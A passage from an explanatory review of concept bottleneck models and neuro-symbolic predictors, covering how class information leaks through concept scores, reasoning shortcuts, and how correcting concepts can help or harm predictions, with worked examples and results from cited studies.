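Restricting the links lowered accuracy only slightly where the concepts were sufficient. On CUB, CREAM's accuracy was about one point below the standard model's on species and six points above it on concepts. Two models that learn dependencies between concepts had even higher concept accuracy, at 90.3% and 94.2%.

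The 8-concept column is the most informative because the true concepts divide the ten equally common classes into only six distinguishable groups, which limits accuracy from the concepts alone to 60%. The standard model reached 91%, which is possible only through leakage. CREAM without the side-channel stayed below 60%. When Kalampalikis and colleagues removed the restrictions on links from concepts to classes, accuracy rose to 67.6%, and to 90.3% when they also dropped the softmax for mutually exclusive concepts. The restriction on class links therefore kept leakage from raising accuracy above the limit here. It doesn't make leakage impossible, since a single "tops" score could still encode three garments by taking three slightly different values.

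The models also responded differently when concepts were corrected in random order. On the 8-concept dataset, the standard model got worse with each correction until it reached the 60% limit, because the true values erased the leaked information. On CUB, some corrections also lowered its accuracy. CREAM with the side-channel improved steadily on all the datasets, and on the smiling task it matched the model with true concepts once all seven concepts were correct.

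CREAM needed fewer corrections on the clothing images partly because of how the test worked. Kalampalikis and colleagues corrected only the CREAM concepts that link directly to a class, which were 6 of the 8 concepts in one set and 9 of the 11 in the other. Correcting an indirect concept such as "clothes" changes the predicted class only if the model also updates the concepts below it, which is optional in CREAM.

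Since corrections leave the side-channel unchanged, Kalampalikis and colleagues estimate how much of the model's predictive power comes through the concepts:

concept channel importance = φ_concepts / (φ_concepts + φ_side)

The two φ values are Shapley-based estimates of how much each channel contributes to accurate predictions. If the result is close to 0, the model's predictions don't depend on its concepts, and correcting them has no effect. Switching the side-channel off more often during training raised the concepts' share, and correcting concepts then improved accuracy more.

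### Right answers from wrong concepts

CREAM and AGAIN train their concept detectors on concept labels. Many related systems, called neuro-symbolic predictors, combine a concept detector with fixed logical rules and usually train on class labels alone. The rules are supposed to force the concepts to take on their intended meanings.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows how wrong concepts can satisfy a rule. In its example, a self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A detector that reports pedestrians as red lights still leads to the right decision every time, even if the training data include every possible situation. But if someone reuses the detector in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would also ignore pedestrians.

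A reasoning shortcut is a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't help, because the wrong concepts already explain the labels perfectly. Shortcuts appeared in experiments even with large and unbiased datasets.

XOR is the simplest case. Suppose an image contains two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and the class is 1 if they differ. Suppose also that the detector has learned to label every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Swapping both digits doesn't change whether they differ, so the predicted class is always right. Now a person corrects the concepts for an image that shows 1 and 0.

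| | First digit | Second digit | Class (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model's reading | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After correcting the first digit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After correcting both digits | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The same happens with every image. Class accuracy is 100% before any correction, 0% after one and 100% again after two, so the shortcut is visible only when the correction is partial. Accuracy after two corrections doesn't measure the detector, because a person has replaced all its outputs and only the rule, which was right from the start, is left. A model with correct fixed rules will always pass a test in which every concept receives its true value.

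Partial correction doesn't expose every shortcut so clearly. Suppose the car's detector swaps pedestrians and red lights. If there is a pedestrian and the light isn't red, the model reports only a red light. Correcting "pedestrian" to present leaves both concepts marked present, and the car still stops. But at a red light with no pedestrian, the model reports only a pedestrian. Correcting "pedestrian" to absent leaves neither concept marked present, so the car drives through the red light. A test that included only the first situation would miss the problem.

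### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues also give a formula for the number of shortcuts that a task allows. It considers every map α from true concept combinations to predicted ones and counts those that never change the class:

number of perfect solutions = Σ over α of 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data}

Here β is the rule, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One of the solutions is intended, and the rest are shortcuts.

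The number of shortcuts depends on the design of the detector as well as the rule. For XOR, the combinations 00 and 11 give class 0, and 01 and 10 give class 1. For each combination, the detector can report either of the two in the same class, so there are 2⁴ = 16 solutions, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the model instead reads each digit separately with the same detector, only two solutions remain, the intended one and the one that swaps 0 and 1.

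The choice of rule also affects whether shortcuts exist. If the class is 2a + b instead of a XOR b, each of the four combinations of a and b has its own class, so there is no shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In its example of four digits with addition constraints, two of the digits can be swapped without violating any constraint.

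Real tasks have too many possible maps to count by hand. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) provide tasks with known shortcuts and a program that estimates how many shortcuts a new task has. They conclude from their tests that getting good concepts is "far-from-solved" for both neuro-symbolic models and ordinary neural networks.

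### Concept labels and additional tasks

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts. If the detector reads each digit separately in the XOR task, one labelled digit is enough to rule out the reversal. With an unrestricted detector, each label fixes only the combination it belongs to. Labelling both digits for one of the four combinations reduces the shortcuts from 15 to 7, and labelling two, three and four combinations leaves 3, 1 and 0. More generally, the worst case requires labelling every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no concept.

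*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* compares remedies and reports that concept labels prevented all shortcuts in tests with digit sums and two sets of artificial images. On BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes, neither concept labels nor the three other remedies tested prevented all shortcuts. One of those three, which uses only a few labelled examples of each concept as reference points, had worked on the artificial tasks. Vision-language models could supply labels at low cost, but they sometimes get even basic concepts wrong.

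A second remedy is to train one detector on several tasks, because a wrong reading that satisfies one rule may violate another. If the XOR model must also predict AND, the number of shortcuts falls from 15 to 3. The combinations 00 and 11 now each have a unique pair of answers, but the 3 shortcuts remain because 01 and 10 have the same answers on both tasks.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives an example with two training images, one showing 4 and 5 and the other 3 and 2. If the only task is addition, a model can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get the sums 9 and 5. Adding multiplication as a second task rules this out, since 3 × 6 is not 20. But a model can still read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, which gives 9 and 20 as before, so the paper is wrong to conclude that only the correct reading gives both the right sums and the right products. A third image showing 4 and 2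 would rule out the remaining wrong readings, since none of them gives a sum of 6. Additional tasks therefore rule out every wrong reading only if the training images also contain the right combinations. In the paper's comparison, this remedy succeeded on digit arithmetic, and nobody had evaluated it on the other kinds of task.

Another approach, which needs no labels, is to require the model to reconstruct the image from its concepts. This prevents the model from merging two digits into one concept, but it still allows a reversal, which loses no information. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) had already discussed the limits of both reconstruction and concept labels.

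### Making the model unsure of doubtful concepts

If some shortcuts remain, the model can at least indicate which concepts to distrust. Ordinary neuro-symbolic predictors do this badly because they tend to be confident even about concepts they have learned wrongly. This is a problem for the rule of correcting the most uncertain concept first, since a detector that classifies every 0 as a 1 with complete certainty would never be selected for correction.

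A method called bears trains several detectors, usually 5 to 10, and rewards them for solving the task with different concepts. Their averaged predictions are uncertain where they disagree. In the driving example, one detector may mistake pedestrians for red lights and another may mistake red lights for pedestrians, while both agree on green lights. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* reports that this gave better warnings than other ways of estimating uncertainty. Using this uncertainty to choose which concepts to label also removed shortcuts with fewer labels. A newer method, NeSyDM, did as well as bears or better with a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step.

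XOR shows why such a method must represent concepts jointly. For an image with the digits 1 and 0, class labels alone can't distinguish the readings 10 and 01, so a well-calibrated model should give each a probability of 0.5. A model that treats the digits as independent can only represent this uncertainty by giving each digit a 50% chance of being 1. That puts a probability of 0.25 on each of 00 and 11, which have the wrong class, so the correct class gets a probability of only 0.5 instead of 1.

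A joint representation would also make partial corrections safe in this case. Once a person confirms that the first digit is 1, only the reading 10 remains, so the second digit becomes 0 and the class stays correct. With independent digits, the same correction leaves both the second digit and the class at 50%.

These results assume that the rules are right and fixed. Most concept bottleneck models learn the step from concepts to classes, so they can also learn the joint shortcuts discussed with LogicCBM, which can be far more numerous than the shortcuts possible under fixed rules. For such models, Bortolotti and colleagues found that existing methods often failed to recover the right concepts and rules, even when several were combined. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* adds that concept labels can make the concepts accurate without making the learned rule correct. Replacing every concept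 with its true value is therefore an informative test for these models after all, because a wrong rule can then give the wrong class.

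## Information hidden in concept scores

A detector can recognise every concept correctly and still pass on hidden information about the class. Suppose species A and B both have red wings, and no other concept in the model separates them. The detector scores "red wing" at 0.71 on photographs of A and at 0.79 on photographs of B. Both scores mean "present", but the class predictor can tell the species apart with one large weight and a cut-off between the two scores. If A's total is always 0 and B's total is 100 × (score − 0.75), B's total is −4 on photographs of A and 4 on photographs of B, so the species with the higher total is always the correct one.

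| Value of "red wing" | Total for B | Predicted species |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (photographs of A) | −4 | A |
| 0.79 (photographs of B) | 4 | B |
| 1 (the true value for both) | 25 | B |
| 0 (false for both) | −75 | A |

The model classifies every photograph correctly until someone overwrites the score with 1. This value is correct for both species, so entering it erases the difference between 0.71 and 0.79, and the model always answers "B". With equal numbers of the two species, accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. Entering the incorrect value 0 also gives 50%, because the model then always answers "A".

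Joint training favors this code because it lowers the total loss. Scoring both species at exactly 1 would bring the concept loss to zero, but the model could then only guess the species, for a class loss of ln 2 = 0.69. With the code, the class loss is 0.02 and the concept loss averages 0.29. At λ = 0.01, the code adds 0.003 in weighted concept loss and cuts the class loss by 0.67. The code still lowers the total loss at λ = 1, and training could reduce the concept loss by moving the scores to 0.91 and 0.99.

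### The findings of 2021 and 2022

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021) examined which parts of the input influence the concept scores and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. They suspected that joint training encourages leakage, which suggested training the detector without the class labels as an easy remedy.

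Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that concept scores can contain information about the label that the true concept values don't. They trained a detector for the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" on handwritten digits, after removing every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always 0. A second network then had to predict from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, although the true concept values would allow only 50% and the detector was trained without the odd and even labels. The scores varied slightly with the shape of the digit, which was enough to improve on guessing.

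In another experiment, the class was positive when at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true. Mahinpei and colleagues labelled only two of the concepts and trained the model jointly. They measured the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With the true values of two concepts, the best possible AUC is 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the unlabelled concept with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a score with information about only its own concept would give 0.5. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't help reliably, because the unit often failed to align with that concept.

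Hard models limit leakage but can't rule it out. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless random concepts, rounded to 0 or 1, carried a surprising amount of information about the images. Ten such concepts can distinguish up to 1,024 groups of images, whatever they are named. Havasi and colleagues reported in 2022 that training the class predictor on soft scores improves class accuracy but harms the concepts and the response to corrections. They named an insufficient concept set as one cause.

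### Measuring leakage

Alshami and colleagues use a measure that compares how much a predicted concept ĉ and its true value c each reveal about the class y:

leakage of concept i = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y)

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the class. In the red-wing example, the leakage is 1 because the species can be predicted perfectly from the score, while the true value gives no information about it.

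In their tests, hard models had almost no leakage by this measure, and soft models had more. The difference in class accuracy was large on PartImageNet, which has 158 classes but only 40 concepts for parts of objects. A classifier given the true concept values reached about 12% accuracy, and the hard models reached 9% to 10%. The standard soft model reached 71%, close to the 77% of an ordinary network. Although 99% of its concept predictions were correct, most of its class accuracy must have come from information that the concept labels don't contain.

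The measure is calculated for one concept at a time, so it can miss information encoded across several concepts. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the class depended on whether "fur" or "tail" had the higher score. If both scores rise and fall together from image to image, neither score alone reveals much about the class, and the measure could be near zero. A companion measure, inter-concept leakage, is how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do.

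A low leakage value can also have an unwelcome cause. In *Measuring What Matters*, the energy-based model had a class leakage of 0.002, compared with 0.052 for a standard model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model. The paper attributes this to the energy-based model predicting the class from the image instead of from its concepts. Extra information about the class therefore doesn't have to pass through the concept scores.

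Park instead uses accuracy to test for leakage. One test shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or its class, so any accuracy above guessing comes from hidden information. The other test compares the model's accuracy when it uses its own concept scores with its accuracy when it is given the true value of every concept. The red-wing model would fail this test because its accuracy would drop from 100% to 50%. Park's model showed no sign of leakage in either test, while the label-free model leaked strongly.

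### Training a score to contain nothing else

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that standard training does not restrict scores to information about their concepts, despite the name "bottleneck". Training only requires each score to predict its concept, so the score can also contain any other information. In the extreme case, the internal value behind "red wing" could encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the concept loss.

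Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds the reverse requirement: the concept must also predict the score. For a yes-or-no concept, the model has a target of 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. The loss becomes

L = class loss + β · concept loss + γ · Σⱼ ½(zⱼ − targetⱼ)²

where zⱼ is the value the detector computes for concept j before any conversion to a probability. The last term penalises every difference between images that share the same true concept value. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each z.

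In the red-wing example, the scores 0.71 and 0.79 correspond to logits of 0.90 and 1.32. The new penalty pulls both logits towards 3. Because the noise is more than twice as large as the gap between them, even the best cut-off would identify the species only about 59% of the time. The model could widen the gap, but the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the target. The targets also determine which number a person should enter in a correction, which is 3 or −3, a value the class predictor was trained on, instead of a percentile chosen afterwards.

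To measure hidden information, Almudévar and colleagues left some image attributes out of the concept labels. They then estimated how much the scores reduced uncertainty about these attributes beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table compares a standard model with the minimal model under its strongest penalty. The MPI3D and Shapes3D datasets contain images of simple objects.

| Dataset | Hidden information, standard | Hidden information, minimal | Class accuracy, standard | Class accuracy, minimal |
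|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the simple images, the penalty removed all the hidden information the test could find, and class accuracy fell to roughly the level the labelled concepts support. On CIFAR-10, it removed almost none. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it remains difficult when images vary a lot. The standard models also stored attributes that were useless for predicting the class, such as vertical position in MPI3D, so the pressure to predict the class isn't the only cause of leakage.

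The correction results are more encouraging for photographs. The standard model's error could rise when several concepts were corrected. Minimal models with a weak or medium penalty responded best to corrections overall, particularly when some concepts remained uncorrected. A stronger penalty helped mainly once most concepts had their true values. On AwA2, where every model had little hidden information, they all responded almost identically.

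These benefits may depend on careful training, because a value near 3 is of little use if the detector assigns it to the wrong images. Almudévar and colleagues report a concept accuracy of about 96% for their model on CUB, but Alshami and colleagues measured only 72% when they trained it themselves, compared with 95% for a standard model.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) penalises all the information that the predicted concepts carry about the image, I(X; C), whereas Almudévar and colleagues target the information about the image that remains once the true concept is known, I(Z; X | C). The penalty on I(X; C) cannot directly distinguish a red wing from a hidden species code, since both are information about the image, and the method relies on the other terms of the loss to keep the useful part.

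They added it to several existing models and report less leakage and a stronger, more predictable response to corrections. It often raised class accuracy too. A jointly trained soft model improved from 70.8% to 72.7% on CUB, and from 79.7% to 86.0% on aPY, another dataset of labelled objects. Adding it made little difference on AwA2. Removing information that helps to identify the class should normally lower accuracy, as it did for the minimal models. Part of the gain may therefore come from reduced overfitting, since any penalty on information about the training images can have that effect.

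### Exchanging detectors between models

If "red wing" means the same thing in two models, the detector from one should work with the class predictor from the other. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) applied this test to five models trained with the same concepts but different random starting points. They paired each detector with the class predictors of the other four models.

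On CUB with λ = 1, the exchange lowered average accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points, from 70.7% to 70.2%. The detectors matched the concept labels 95.7% of the time. Given the true concept values, the class predictors identified 99.5% of the birds, so the labels already distinguished nearly all the species and a hidden code was largely unnecessary.

The second dataset consisted of artificial pictures, each with one shape. Ten concepts recorded its shape, colour, size and position, and the task had five classes. The researchers also lowered λ for this dataset.

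| λ | Own detector | Exchanged detector | Concepts correct | True concept values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |

At λ = 0.01, each model still classified almost every picture correctly, but pairing its class predictor with another model's detector reduced accuracy to the 20% expected from guessing. Correcting every concept lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 23.3% (last column). Each detector had learned its own way of encoding information in the concept scores, which only its own class predictor could use. A few exchanged pairs worked by chance, so the results varied widely.

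Koh and colleagues also used λ = 0.01 for their joint bird model, and Vemuri and colleagues used it for LogicCBM on CUB. The same λ can have a different effect in another model, because its effect depends on the number of concepts and whether the software adds or averages their losses. Neither model has been given this test, which would be a simple way to check whether its scores form a private code.

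A successful exchange is weaker evidence than a failed one. If red-winged birds always appear in front of reeds, every detector may learn to recognise reeds instead of red wings, and exchanging the detectors will still work. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez mention a similar risk for wings that always appear against a blue background. Their test finds codes that differ between training runs but can miss a mistake that all the runs share.

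High average agreement between detectors can also hide disagreement on single concepts. On a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five CUB detectors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The prediction was "shiny cowbird", another dark species. A person should check a concept when detectors disagree like this, even if each one gives a probability near 0 or 1.

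To discourage private codes, the researchers trained one detector with five class predictors at once and randomly hid a fifth of the concepts from each. This raised accuracy after an exchange from 26% to 49% at λ = 0.1, but accuracy reached only 27% at λ = 0.01. Raising λ to 1 completely solved the problem on this task, where the concept labels were exact and sufficient.

### Correct and deliberately wrong corrections

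Leakage can also enter earlier, in the features the detector uses to compute the concept scores. In one example from *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) covered the relevant parts of a hummingbird. The scores of several affected concepts rose instead of falling, and two of the four concepts shown became wrong. The model still identified the species correctly.

Huang and colleagues look for the cause in the network's filters, the units that respond to visual patterns. They group filters that tend to respond together and compute two measures. Group coherence is high if the filters in each group respond mainly to the same concept. Concept coverage is high if most of the filters relevant to a concept are in one group. The concept integrity score is the square root of the product of these two measures. Their own model adds a training penalty that makes filters similar within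 groups and different between groups.

On CUB, this raised the integrity score from 0.50 to 0.62. Class accuracy rose from 65.3% to 68.7%, and concept accuracy stayed at about 91%. A concept embedding model had similar accuracy but an integrity score of only 0.36, so accuracy doesn't measure how a network organises its filters.

They then ran a control like the one in *REC-CBM*, entering true concept values in one experiment and deliberately wrong ones in another. A model that bypasses its concepts should respond weakly to both. The concept embedding model gained less from true values and lost less from wrong values than the model with the filter penalty. The pattern was similar on AwA2 and photographs of celebrities.

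The link between integrity and correction is less clear than this comparison suggests. With true values, the new model's gain only approached that of the standard model, which had a lower integrity score on all three datasets. On the celebrity photographs, the standard model's integrity score was also lower than the concept embedding model's. Each result comes from a single training run, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the response to corrections does not directly measure leakage.

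Testing both true and wrong values is still useful because it would expose the red-wing model, which gets 50% accuracy with either. Testing only true values would show that accuracy falls but not why. Testing only wrong values would show the same fall, which might suggest that the model uses the concept properly.

### Random words as concepts

Without human concept labels, leakage can be so strong that the concepts' names hardly matter. Tapli and colleagues showed this with random strings of letters, as the first section described. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) used random words on CUB and varied how many concepts contributed to a decision. They counted the concepts needed to make up 95% of the total contribution to a class, where each concept contributes the size of its score times its weight.

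In their first test, they labelled concepts as Shi and colleagues did, with an object detector that looks for each concept only in images of certain classes. When they replaced the concepts with random words, the model nearly matched an ordinary network's 77% accuracy while using only one or two words per decision. If a word can be marked "present" only in photographs of cardinals, learning to detect it is almost the same as learning to detect cardinals.

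Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, label training images in a similar way. They replace the learned class predictor with a sum of the probabilities of the concepts on each class's list, so no large weight can amplify the gap between 0.71 and 0.79. But they mark a concept as present in a training image only if it is on the list for the image's true class, so a concept listed for only one class can become a label for that class.

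When De Santis and colleagues had the object detector search every image for every concept, accuracy fell for both real concepts and random words. Real concepts were slightly more accurate when few contributed. The researchers' own model takes its concepts from patterns that an ordinary network has already learned, and a language model names the patterns and labels example images. In this model, real names were clearly more accurate than random words when three to five concepts contributed, but the two were about equally accurate with ten or more.

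Limiting the number of contributing concepts makes it harder for the class predictor to recover the original image features, but using random words as concepts still gave accuracy well above chance. Models with random-word concepts can't be tested by correction, because nobody can say whether a random word is true of a bird, so there is no true value to enter.

### Leakage poisoning

Hidden information can help a model when its concepts are incomplete, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless, a claim the next section discusses. But hidden information becomes a problem when images differ from the training data. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studied corrections on such images, for example photographs with random black and white pixels. Corrections should be especially useful here, because a person can often still recognise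 a bird's features in the photograph.

In a standard model, a correction replaces a concept's score with the same constant for every image. Once a person has corrected all the concepts, the class predictor receives the same values for a noisy photograph as for a clean one. In the experiments, the standard model's accuracy on clean and noisy images converged as the number of corrections grew.

In concept embedding models, even a corrected concept's vector contains other information from the image. On a noisy photograph, this information can be unlike anything in the training data, causing errors in the class prediction. Even after every concept had been corrected, accuracy on noisy photographs remained much lower than on clean ones. The researchers call this leakage poisoning. Models with an extra unlabelled channel have the same weakness.

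They propose a minimum standard for corrections, called bounded intervenability. After a person corrects any set S of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that knows only those corrected values:

accuracy after correcting S ≥ average of P(y | c_S)

Here P(y | c_S) is the probability of the true class y given the corrected values. If knowing that a bird has red wings is enough to guess its class correctly half the time, a model should be right at least half the time after that correction, no matter how noisy the photograph is. The red-wing model only just meets this standard, but a poisoned model can fall below it.

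Their proposed fix, MixCEM, splits each concept's vector into a fixed part, which is the same for all images, and a residual part computed from the image:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p̂)) · residual part

H(p̂) is the entropy of the predicted concept probability, which measures uncertainty from 0 to 1. The model keeps 92% of the residual at a probability of 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. The detector's predictions were noticeably less certain on noisy images, so less hidden information passes through when it is most likely to mislead. Training also includes a loss for predicting the class from only the fixed parts and true concept values, which prepares the class predictor to work without the residuals.

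On clean photographs, MixCEM kept the benefit of hidden information. With a quarter of the CUB concepts, it reached 74.5% accuracy before correction, compared with 74.4% for a concept embedding model and 56.5% for a standard model. On noisy images, corrections helped it much more than they helped other models that let extra information through. The largest improvement over the concept embedding model was about 48%, on a version of AwA2 with a tenth of its concepts.

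MixCEM usually met the minimum standard, but it fell short on CIFAR-10 and for part of the correction curve on celebrity faces. The researchers suspect that both datasets have unreliable concept labels. When the concepts were incomplete, corrections didn't always bring accuracy back to its level on clean images. The gate depends on the detector becoming uncertain, so a detector that is confidently wrong about a strange image would let the residual through. If noise also makes a wing unrecognisable to the expert, the expert can't correct its colour, and some of the poisoned information may remain.

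## When correcting some of the concepts makes the prediction worse

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Labelling concepts is expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need, so real concept sets are usually incomplete. Generating the concepts automatically doesn't solve this, since label-free models also tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. A useful model therefore needs information from the image beyond its concepts, and this leakage is benign if correcting concepts still improves the prediction.

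### What makes leakage benign

Leakage was harmful in the red-wing model because a correction overwrote the score that held the hidden difference between species A and B. Suppose the model instead scores "red wing" close to 1 for both species and records the difference in an extra channel, as 0 for A and 1 for B. Setting "red wing" to 1 then leaves the recorded difference intact.

Espinosa Zarlenga generalises this by splitting what the model passes on for each concept into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction replaces, and a remainder Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. Leakage is benign under two conditions:

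sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that the remainders R contain everything the image X reveals about the class Y beyond the true concepts C. Localisation means that the replaceable part of a concept adds as much information about the class as the true concept would add to the other true concepts. Here Ĉ₋ᵢ is what the model passes on for the other concepts, and C₋ᵢ is their true values. Localisation would fail if the extra channel also recorded whether a wing is red. The "red wing" score would then add nothing new, and the class predictor could rely on the copy in the channel, which doesn't change when the score is corrected.

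Both conditions describe what information is available, not how the class predictor uses it. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore calls benign leakage necessary but not sufficient for a model to be both accurate and correctable. For example, hybrid models keep their concepts separate from the extra channel, but with ordinary joint training they can barely respond to corrections.

The proposed remedy is to add a loss for wrong class predictions after every concept has been set to its true value:

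L_int = average of L_class(f(g(x) with all concepts corrected), y)

If the class predictor is flexible enough, the lowest value this loss can reach is H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). The first term depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by putting more information about the class into R, which is what sufficiency requires. This proof assumes that localisation holds. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation on the hypothesis that networks tend to learn simple solutions, since reading a concept from where its true value appears is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

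Earlier methods had a similar effect. Independent training fits the class predictor only on true concept values. For concept embedding models, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected randomly chosen concepts during training. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) instead trained the model to select the concepts for a person to correct. Its training also penalises wrong predictions after a simulated series of corrections, more heavily when the series is longer.

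### The evidence for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the loss on a version of CUB with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 unlabelled units reached 73.3% accuracy before correction, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without an extra channel. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting concepts greatly improved the hybrid model's accuracy when it was trained with the new loss, but not when it was trained without it.

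To check whether the hybrid model used its concepts sensibly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared its five largest weights for each species with the independent model's. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same. Two independent models with different random starting points shared 4.5, and a hybrid model without the new loss shared only 2.0 with the independent model. This shows that the hybrid model ranks its named concepts much as an independent model does, but not how much those concepts contribute, because 500 unlabelled units with small weights can together outweigh five concepts with large ones. The 26-point difference in accuracy suggests that the unlabelled units matter a great deal. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can't fully explain an incomplete task either.

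Another experiment is more relevant to what corrections can reveal about meaning. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned 22 units of an ordinary network to the 22 concepts and trained it with the new loss, but without any loss for predicting concepts. Correcting these units improved the class predictions. The units also became partly aligned with the concepts, with an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the hybrid model's concept scores. Training can therefore directly make a model respond well to corrections, even when its scores are mediocre detectors of their named concepts.

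The loss doesn't help in the same way if a correction overwrites the leaked information. On a version of AwA2 with 9 of its 85 concepts, leaked information made standard joint models more accurate than independent ones before correction, but the joint models' accuracy fell as concepts were corrected.

### Endpoint harm and partial harm

The loss L_int covers only the case where a person has corrected every concept. In practice, someone may check five concepts out of 50 and stop. Verghese and colleagues therefore measure the effect of correcting any set of concepts S:

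η(S) = R_S − R_∅

R_S is the task risk, meaning the average loss in predicting the class, after the concepts in S are set to their true values. R_∅ is the risk before any correction. If the model has an extra channel, its values stay the same throughout. A positive η(S) is intervention harm. It is endpoint harm if S contains all the labelled concepts and partial harm if it contains only some.

### A proof that the two conditions are not enough

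Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a concept can cause arbitrarily large harm even when leakage is benign, as defined above. For any small ε and any large M, they can construct a case where localisation holds exactly, sufficiency falls short by less than ε, and correcting the concept causes harm greater than M.

Their construction has one labelled concept C and one unlabelled property U. Each is 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the other. The model has to predict the number Y = C + bU, where b is a constant greater than 1. Its concept detector is wrong with a small probability p. The extra channel stores Z = Ĉ XOR U, which records whether U differs from the *predicted* concept Ĉ, rather than U itself. The model can recover U exactly by computing Ĉ XOR Z, so it predicts Ĉ + b(Ĉ XOR Z).

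Suppose b = 10 and an image has C = 1 and U = 0, so the right answer is 1. The detector wrongly predicts 0 for the concept.

| | Concept | Extra channel | Recovered U | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 100 |

The correction fixes the concept but breaks the code for U, because the channel's value represented U only in combination with the detector's mistake. The same thing happened when someone corrected only one of the two reversed digits under a fixed XOR rule.

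If the detector is wrong for 1% of images, correction raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1, a harm of 0.99. In general, if the detector is wrong for a fraction p of images, the harm is (b² − 1)p. For exact sufficiency, the channel would have to carry 0.693 nats of information about Y beyond the true concept, and it falls short by only 0.056 nats. Decreasing p reduces this shortfall further, and increasing b can make the harm arbitrarily large.

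A better class predictor would not solve the problem, because once C replaces Ĉ, the channel gives the wrong value of U for 1% of images. Even the best possible predictor would then have an average squared error of b²p(1 − p) = 0.99. This result is therefore stronger than Espinosa Zarlenga's warning that the class predictor also has to respond well to corrections.

However, the theorem does not show that training with L_int must fail. Storing U directly in the channel would make that loss much lower, so minimizing it favors replacing the harmful code. The harm can grow without limit only if the scale of the outcome can. The prediction is wrong for 1% of images both before and after the correction, which changes only the size of the errors.

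### Harm along the way

Verghese and colleagues first used artificial data to test whether partial harm occurs in trained models. Their hybrid models had five labelled concepts, and the class also depended on 2 to 15 unlabelled ones. They tested all 32 possible sets of corrections and all 120 orders of making them. In models trained without a loss for corrections, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. Training with L_int removed the average endpoint harm but left some partial harm.

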